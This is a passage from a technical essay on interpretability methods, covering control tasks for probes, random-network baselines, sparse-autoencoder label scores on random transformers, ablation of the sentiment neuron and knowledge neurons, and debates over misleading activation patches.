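| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The first two rows have almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the larger probe could memorise nearly the whole random dictionary. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, made the MLP probes slightly less selective on this task.

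The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP probe often tagged the singular name "Systems", in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate signals, a plural ending and a proper noun, in a way that ELMo had not. If so, the probe's output partly reflects a computation that happens only in the probe.

Linear probes are not always the right choice, however. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the MLP probes were more accurate even after tuning for selectivity. Some information about sentence structure may be encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

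The last two rows of the table matter most for choosing a baseline, because they show that a comparison with random weights can miss a real difference when two networks reach similar accuracy in different ways. The untrained network in the bottom row puts random recurrent layers on top of ELMo's own word vectors, and a probe on ELMo's second layer is only slightly more accurate than a probe on this network. But the control score is lower for the second layer, which shows that word identity is harder to read from it. A probe there is less able to look up each word's usual tag, so it must be relying on something else, which Hewitt and Liang infer is information the network built from context. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might miss this and conclude that the second layer contains nothing about part of speech beyond the word vectors.

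*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy really measures the probe. It introduces a probe that works by prompting the language model. This probe reached 74.48% on a control task of this kind, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That made it the worst of the probes compared on selectivity, although a different test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that random labels do not stop the activations from containing what the control task needs. That must be right, because the control task is a function of word identity, which activations carry. In the table above, one kind of linear probe scores anywhere from 65.2% to 75.7% on the control task depending on which activations it reads, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe.

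### Controls for sentence labels

A sentiment label applies to a whole review, and reviews rarely repeat, so a probe cannot do well on new reviews by memorising the labels of old ones. The researcher has to look for another shortcut in the data. For example, if most reviews of the same film agree, the probe might identify the film from its characters' names and predict that film's usual label. A suitable control task would give each film a random label and apply it to all of that film's reviews.

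*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to do this for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than the second control on AUROC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5. The average margin was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. For sentiment, the equivalent control would shuffle the labels among the reviews of each film.

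Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is simpler and more common, but beating the resulting baseline rules out little besides luck. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geography, shuffles the targets 10 times and uses the average score as its baseline. Shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so even a probe that is good at memorising should do no better on new data than the mix of labels allows. Ten shuffles are also too few for the rank-based test, because p could not fall below 1/11, or about 0.09.

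### Information the network never needed

A probe can pass all of these comparisons and still find something that the network does not need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help these networks with the task. The researchers trained other networks on the same amount of ordinary data, then probed both groups for tense.

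In one design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% on the networks that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% on the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it had not simply memorised them. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy in that design dropped to 63.1% and 63.8%. Both figures were still above chance, and accuracy was still about as high on the networks that had seen only the past tense, for which tense was useless, as on the others, for which it might have helped.

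They also built an artificial task to make clear which information was relevant. Networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. In one version, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, but it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep some of their input only because nothing makes them discard it.

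A large language model has a lot of spare capacity to represent information. A probe will very likely find sentiment somewhere in the model, but some of the layers where it finds sentiment very likely do not use it.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Random networks are also a problem for the labels of SAE features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. Some copies had entirely random weights, some kept their trained embeddings, and some were the original models before training. For 100 features sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote a label and then used it to judge which marked words in a text had activated the feature.

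For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, scores fell almost to chance. The labels seem to depend on the same word entering the network in the same form each time. This happens in a random network as well as in a trained one, which helps to explain the overlap.

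One feature in a randomized model got a label that begins "Adjectives describing size", but in all its top examples it activated on the single word "small". Other features in random networks responded to "tasks", "trainers" or "papers". The labels for these features scored well because a feature that tracks one word is easy to predict.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomized networks differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models this spread increased in later layers, while in randomized models it stayed low. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still matched their labels well. The researchers argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something real in a trained model, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real there. The gap between trained and random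 models also varied with model size. It was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in a model with a single layer.

Researchers can also keep the network and randomize part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which some weights stay at their random starting values. When a probe could use the best five features for each concept, the partly random SAEs came within 3% to 8% of the trained ones. I suspect this is partly the search problem again, since a large dictionary of random directions offers many chances to find five that happen to work. A researcher who picks one sentiment feature from the thousands in an SAE should run the same search on a random dictionary.

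### Choosing the comparison for the claim

Each of these baselines keeps some properties fixed and destroys others, so a better score for the real network rules out only the explanations that would apply equally to the baseline.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its inputs | The score is luck |
| Control task | The network, and a shortcut such as word identity | The probe merely memorised the shortcut |
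| Fully random weights | The architecture, and which word is which | Any network of this shape would do as well |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The trained word vectors | The word vectors supply everything |
| Training that makes the property useless | Most of what training teaches | The property would be there whether or not it helped |
| Random rotation of a layer | Everything that a linear probe can read | Any other axis would do as well as this neuron |

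The rotation in the last row is one of the baselines Méloux and colleagues recommend, and it shows why a baseline has to fit the claim. Rotating a layer's activations turns every neuron into a mixture of the original ones. A linear probe whose weights are rotated to match gets the same score as before, so the comparison can't test a claim about a direction. It is useful for a claim about a single neuron. If the best of 768 rotated axes predicts sentiment as well as the best of 768 neurons, then the neuron isn't special. Similarly, annotators found random directions in BERT as meaningful as its neurons.

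Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that beating random weights is a weak test. Nobody believes that BERT is a random network, so ruling that out does little to show that a direction encodes sentiment rather than, say, the presence of words like "wonderful". But the test is worth running because it takes little effort and published methods, including some causal ones, have failed it. I would require a result to pass it before saying that a model learned to represent something, but I would not treat passing as evidence about which of several related concepts the model learned.

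Failing the test is not conclusive either. Sentiment is readable from a random network with help from the probe, so a tie between the trained and random networks shows that training was not needed to make sentiment readable, but it does not refute the claim that sentiment is readable. The trained network may also use information it inherited from its input, so the direction can affect the output even if a probe on a random network scores as well.

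The best way to make the test stricter is often to change the reviews and keep the same random networks. A scrambled word count does well on ordinary reviews, so the trained network has little room to do better. On near-misses such as "a wonderful cast, completely wasted", a word count should do little better than guessing. If a probe trained on ordinary reviews still works on near-misses when it reads BERT's activations, but fails when it reads those of random networks, the difference must come from something BERT learned.

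## Removing the unit: the sentiment neuron and other ablation tests

Researchers use ablation to test whether a network relies on the information that a probe can read. The sentiment neuron is the best-known case, and its result is easy to misinterpret.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was an LSTM, a network that reads text in order and keeps a running state, here of 4,096 units. Its only training task was to predict the next byte (roughly the next character), with no labels for which reviews were positive.

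The researchers then trained a linear probe on the state at the end of each text, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, says they noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, then found one that predicted sentiment almost by itself. On IMDb film reviews, this unit's activations formed two clumps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held "almost all information" about sentiment that the model retained.

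They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews. The samples at +1 were mostly positive ("Best hammock ever!") and those at −1 mostly negative, although some negative samples included positive sentences. The paper prints a few samples for each setting and gives no success rate.

Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest trained the model again and also found one strongly predictive unit (*On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, 2019). Its sign was reversed, as it had been in a reproduction by Nvidia. The sign does not matter, because a network can hold the same information with either sign if the weights applied to the unit's output are reversed too.

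For the deletion test, they returned to the original model's weights and trained probes with and without the neuron. The table gives accuracy on four datasets: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short film reviews (MR), customer reviews of products (CR) and IMDb.

| Units available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
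| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron let the probe classify about two more sentences correctly in SST's test set of roughly 1,900. Donnelly and Roegiest say that the neuron appears to hinder the probe on SST, but it is safer to call such a small gain no change. On the other datasets, deleting the neuron lowered the probe's score by between 0.5 and 0.7 points.

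They then trained 1,000 probes on SST, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. Including that neuron can't explain the result, because a random set of 100 units would contain it only 2.4% of the time. But a probe with 100 weights has an advantage over a single cut-off. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) reports that classifiers on enough random BERT neurons also do reasonably well at part-of-speech tagging. And since probes on untrained networks can classify film reviews, some of the sentiment information in the 100 units may not come from training. The experiment shows that sentiment information is widespread in the model, but not that any other single unit predicts sentiment as well as the sentiment neuron.

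Training this kind of model on these reviews does produce a unit that predicts sentiment well, but the claim that this neuron holds most of the model's sentiment information failed. The IMDb results made that claim look stronger than it was, because the neuron alone comes within a point of the full probe there. On SST, the neuron alone makes 39% more errors than the full probe, and even on IMDb, the other units hold nearly everything a probe needs. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a sentiment direction, rather than a single unit, in GPT-2 Small, a later transformer.

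### What the deletion did not test

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the second probe's inputs but left it intact in the language model. An LSTM feeds its state back into itself at every step, so the neuron could still influence the other 4,095 units throughout a review. Some of the information the second probe found may have come from the neuron.

For the same reason, their experiment doesn't show whether the model needs the neuron to write or predict text. Testing that requires disabling the neuron while the model runs. One could give the model the first half of a negative review, hold the neuron at a neutral value, and see whether the continuation is still negative. Training a new probe on the remaining units would then show whether they can track sentiment without the neuron. Radford and colleagues did intervene on the running model by pushing the neuron to an extreme,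 and their samples suggest that the model uses it. But extreme values can have effects that a unit's ordinary activations don't.

Retraining a probe after deleting one of its features shows whether the information is available elsewhere, while keeping the probe frozen shows only whether that probe relied on the feature. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses a frozen probe that detects AI-written text from BERT's activations. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six text generators, compared with up to 0.06 for random neurons. For the sixth, from Cohere, accuracy fell by 1.06 points. This experiment, too, tests whether the probe relies on the neurons, not whether BERT does.

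### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the other units that might produce it are removed. Redundancy can make a unit sufficient but not necessary. This happens if units A and B both have an activation of 1 on positive reviews and 0 on negative ones, and the later layers use whichever activation is larger.

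| Working units | Signal on positive reviews | Signal on negative reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| B (A removed) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| A (B removed) | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If a model can use either of two units to do a task, removing one of them changes nothing, but removing both makes the model fail. A researcher who only removes one unit at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a unit.

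Removing a unit sometimes changes the margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, without changing accuracy. If the later layers instead added A and B and classified a review as positive when the sum passed 0.5, accuracy would again stay at 100% after one removal. But the sum on positive reviews would fall from 2 to 1, which would reduce the margin. In the first version of the example, the margin stays the same too.

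Real networks can also compensate for damage. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites two examples. Wang and colleagues studied backup attention heads, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones. McGrath and colleagues studied later layers that make up for a missing earlier one.

The remedy is to remove units in combination. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all in three small language models, using two-step questions. One asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and the models correctly answered Scar. Yavuz then patched in the 12 neurons' activations from a question asking who the main character is, and the models preferred Simba. Four of the neurons were enough to cause this change in the Qwen model, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

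Across all questions and models, patching the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of the right answer, presumably because a small push is then enough. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data. Showing that a group of neurons changes an answer therefore doesn't establish how many of them are needed, or whether other neurons could have the same effect.

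Testing whether a proposed circuit is sufficient for a behaviour means removing everything else from the running model. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, does this by zeroing every component outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains. The test is severe because the circuit has to work in conditions that did not occur in training.

### Are selective units more important?

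Researchers tend to single out units like the sentiment neuron because they respond so differently to different classes of input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether such units matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 2/4, or 0.5. One that activates for a single class scores 1.

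They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428. The more selective units in that network tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than other units.

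Overall loss can hide the effect of removing a unit that responds to only one class in ten. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a follow-up by Zhou and colleagues in which ablating selective units reduced accuracy on particular classes, but gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. A test of a sentiment neuron should therefore measure the model's performance on sentiment separately from its general performance.

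Leavitt and Morcos raise two deeper objections to ablating single units. Redundancy can hide a unit's role, as in the example above. Also, a trained network has adapted to having the unit, so removing it can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit. To test that, they added a term to the loss during training that penalised or rewarded average selectivity.

When they penalised selectivity in a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a CIFAR-10 network, they cut selectivity to two-fifths of its usual level without reducing accuracy, and cutting it to about a twentieth lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity made both networks less accurate. They trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

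The penalty might only have moved class information from individual units to other directions. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combination of units with the highest selectivity. Its selectivity fell as the penalty grew, so the information had not simply moved to other directions.

These results concern image classifiers and their class labels, and they may not extend to a concept such as sentiment in a language model. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) also reports that selectivity seems to help networks learn during the first passes through the data. Even if networks can work without selective units, a particular network may still use the ones it has. But the finding does mean that we can't assume a unit matters just because it looks meaningful.

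### Choosing what to put in the unit's place

A unit always has some activation, so removing the unit means choosing a replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

| Method | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Also removes any constant signal the unit supplies |
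| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a dataset | The average may be a value the unit rarely takes |
| Peak ablation | The unit's most common activation | The most common value may itself carry information |
| Resampled ablation | Its activation on another input | Brings in information about that input |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the model's loss lowest | The researcher has to search for it |

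Yavuz tested a small Qwen model on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the margin between the two answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same selected neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this would be good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

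But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their average, or with their values on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The model relied on these neurons for a roughly constant signal, which could not have determined which city it named. A comparison with random neurons could not reveal this, because the random neurons did not supply such a signal.

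Mean ablation avoids this mistake but suits the sentiment neuron poorly, because the neuron's activations on IMDb reviews form two clusters and the average falls between them, where few real reviews do. Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another review, which keeps the value realistic and lets a researcher choose the sentiment of that review. A value from a review of the same sentiment should change the output little, while one from a review of the opposite sentiment should shift it. If both replacements disrupt the output equally, the neuron is encoding something other than sentiment.

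No ablation method always does the least damage. Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in their CIFAR-10 networks. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the activations of half the attention neurons in four models. Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean, 48.0% with zero, and 27.0% or less with resampling. Their resampling replaced thousands of neurons' activations at once with ones from unrelated or random text, whereas Yavuz swapped the activations of 12 neurons between nearly identical questions, so the two resampling results don't conflict.

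Whatever the replacement, the researcher has to rule out general damage to the model. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) compares its ablated neurons with random ones from the same kind of module and with neurons that have large weights. It also counts how many random neurons must be ablated before the model collapses to a similar degree.

Comparing an ablation's effects on two predictions for the same input is an even stronger control. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a network that solves number puzzles, using 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. The network divided its probability about evenly between the two correct moves. Mean-ablating the neurons for the cell it was about to fill lowered that move's probability by 0.59 but barely affected the other cell, whereas general damage would have hurt both. A similar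 test for a sentiment neuron could check whether the model can still identify which film a review is about.

### Knowledge neurons

The same questions arise over a bolder claim, that a handful of neurons store a fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and scored each neuron in its MLP blocks by how much it contributed to the right answer. If w is the neuron's usual activation on the sentence, and P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to x, the score is

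w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0).

The left side adds up the neuron's influence as its activation rises from zero to its usual value. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. The right side follows from basic calculus, so the score is the probability lost when that neuron alone is set to zero.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected neurons with high attribution scores that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact, about four per fact. Zeroing these "knowledge neurons" reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing a comparison group of neurons, chosen for high activation, reduced the probability by only 1.5%.

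The zeroing result is weaker evidence than it looks because the score had already selected neurons whose removal lowers the probability, which is the non-independence error again. An editing experiment by Dai and colleagues is better evidence. They altered the output weights of about four neurons and changed BERT's top answer to a new one they had chosen in 34.4% of cases. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

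*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the search to grammar and found one BERT neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely, including words not used in the search. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often appears with plural nouns but can also be used with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, and only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

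Zeroing these neurons also changed BERT's choice between a right and a wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on other models, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time. Low rates like these are compatible with a 29% fall in probability, because an answer that drops from 0.60 to 0.43 can still be the model's first choice.

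Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Their results are good evidence against the claim that a fact is located in a few neurons. The results do not refute the weaker claim that such neurons help produce the answer, and they do not show where else the fact might be.

In a small test reported in *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) identified the 20 highest-ranked neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small for each of 20 prompts. Eight neurons made the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which would be unexpected if each neuron stored a particular fact. Zeroing the top 20 *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust a prediction that the attention layers have already supplied.

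The overlap between prompts is the more convincing result. The rise in probability is puzzling because zeroing any single neuron with a positive score must lower the probability. Either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking included some with negative scores. Balogh also took 20 neurons from a single prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues compared several prompts and kept about four. Balogh leaves open whether BERT works the same way.

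*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing most MLP neurons doesn't significantly change a model's predictions. *ACE* (2025), which removes 27 neurons linked to the right answer in Qwen3-8B, suggests that correct output depends on a sparse set of specialised neurons. These results are compatible if only a few neurons are necessary for a given answer. Even removing a set of neurons that stores a fact might have little effect, since *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) describes facts that are each stored in several distinct sets.

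Many researchers still think that MLP layers hold much of a model's factual knowledge, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence for this strong. This claim is about whole layers, so it could be true even if no fact is stored in its own set of four neurons.

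## Swapping activations along a direction: when patching misleads

Ablation removes a signal, while patching replaces it with the signal from another input. Patching can therefore test a more specific claim. If a direction carries sentiment, replacing a negative review's activation along that direction with a positive review's should make the model treat the negative review as positive. But such a patch can succeed even when the model does not normally use the direction.

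### How the patch works

Let x be a layer's activation on one input, x_source its activation on another, and v a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

x′ = x + v vᵀ(x_source − x).

The term vᵀ(x_source − x) is the difference between the two inputs' scores on v. The patched activation therefore has the source's score on v, and everything perpendicular to v stays the same. In the invented two-neuron layer, patching from "A lovely film" into "Two hours I want back" moves the activation from (2, −2) to (3.32, −0.24). Patching a single neuron is the special case where v lies along that neuron's axis, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out.

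### An effect from two directions that do nothing

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how patching along a direction can mislead. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the output but is 0 for every review. A researcher patches from a positive review, (1, 0), into a negative one, (0, 0).

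| Patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (1/2, −1/2) | −1/2 |

For the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the two reviews' scores differ by 1/√2. Multiplying that difference by v gives a patch of (1/2, 1/2), so the output moves by half the difference in the first coordinate. The patch gets its size from the first coordinate, where the reviews differ, but half of the change goes into the second coordinate, which affects the output even though no review would ever activate it.

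Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected, because no value of it can change the output. They call the second dormant, because swapping its values between real inputs has almost no effect, although some other value would change the output. Patching along a direction at angle φ to the first axis changes the output by cos φ sin φ. This effect is largest at 45°, where the direction weights the two coordinates equally.

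### Searching for a direction by its effect

A researcher is unlikely to pick the diagonal by chance, but a search can find it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, works like this:

1. Propose a simple algorithm that the model might follow, with an internal variable such as "the review is positive".
2. Take pairs of inputs and work out what the algorithm would output for one if that variable had its value from the other.
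3. Patch the model along a trial direction, and adjust the direction by gradient descent until the model's outputs match the algorithm's.

This training rewards a direction for its effect on the output. In the example above, it would choose the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues applied DAS to GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after words like "John gave a drink to". The model usually continues with the other name, "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

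DAS nevertheless found a direction inside that MLP block that appeared to carry the name's position. The block's output weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. The researchers split the learned direction into the part that affects the output and the part that doesn't, then patched along each. They did the same for a direction in the residual stream, splitting it by what affects the heads that copy the name. In the table, removing 100% of the margin would make the two names equally likely on average.

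| Patched activation | Margin removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: part that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: part that is ignored | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: part that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: part that is ignored | 13.9% | 0.4% |
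| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, the effect depends on combining the two parts, and replacing the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the original answer. In the residual stream, the part the model reads accounts for most of the effect. The residual direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

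Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the block learned. They expect such directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the block receives the signal and can write to the later component even if it normally doesn't.

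The same problem affects claims about where a model stores facts. In the version published in 2024, Makelov, Lange and colleagues tested 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. For example, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching an MLP block along one learned direction. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

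The 2023 version also connects these patches to ROME, a method that edits facts by changing an MLP block's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention along one direction closely approximated a ROME edit, and this intervention also depended on a disconnected part. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored.

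### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that these results reflect distributed representations, in which a concept is spread over many neurons. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason to expect this variation to occur only in directions that later layers use. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too.

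Their main argument uses a small network from the original paper. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x) for an input x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it returns x. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching with only the first part raises it to 1.8, an increase of 0.8, or 20% of the full effect. A researcher who treats a large drop in the effect as the sign of an illusion would reject the correct explanation.

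This calculation leaves the read part at its original length, which is less than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the full effect and gives an output of 5. But in this network, the test cannot distinguish the correct direction from the supposedly illusory one, (1, 1, 0)/√2, with or without rescaling. Both give 5 after rescaling, and without it the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction.

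Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions' roles. They point out that in a real transformer, a rotation like this would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. They think the mixture would make a worse explanation, since these components seem to do different jobs.

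Wu and colleagues also consider the language-model evidence weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add, correctly, that a large percentage drop in margin can reflect a tiny change in probability. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the margin falls by about half. But GPT-2's average margin was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial change for one MLP block.

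The criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. The experiment trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction could have learned to produce one particular answer. It would then match a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts.

### What the disagreement leaves open

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main result, in which a learned direction flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. Both groups expect directions with large disconnected parts to be common in MLP blocks, and both think DAS can find meaningful directions. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper. That version reports that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

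They disagree about what a successful patch is evidence for. Given the table of patches in the two-coordinate example, one could say that the layer ignores sentiment, or that it has two sentiment directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, whose effects always cancel. Makelov and colleagues find exact cancellation implausible in real models, especially if it had to occur in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would regard well-supported cases as interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

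Doubts that the model uses the MLP direction on ordinary inputs seem justified, because replacing the block's whole activation did not move the answer towards the other name. But a large disconnected part is not enough to dismiss a direction.

### Comparing the direction with the whole activation

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the effect of patching the whole activation as the standard comparison. To a first approximation, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to that effect. In the two-coordinate example, the effects are 1/2 and −1/2, which sum to 0. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the remaining directions moves the output the opposite way.

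This can happen even if the model does use the concept. Suppose the output is now the sum of the two coordinates, and the reviews still differ only in the first. Patching the first coordinate moves the output by 1, and so does patching both. But patching along the direction at 22.5° to the first axis moves it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction moves it by −0.207. A search that rewards larger effects will select the 22.5° direction, even though only the first coordinate changes with sentiment.

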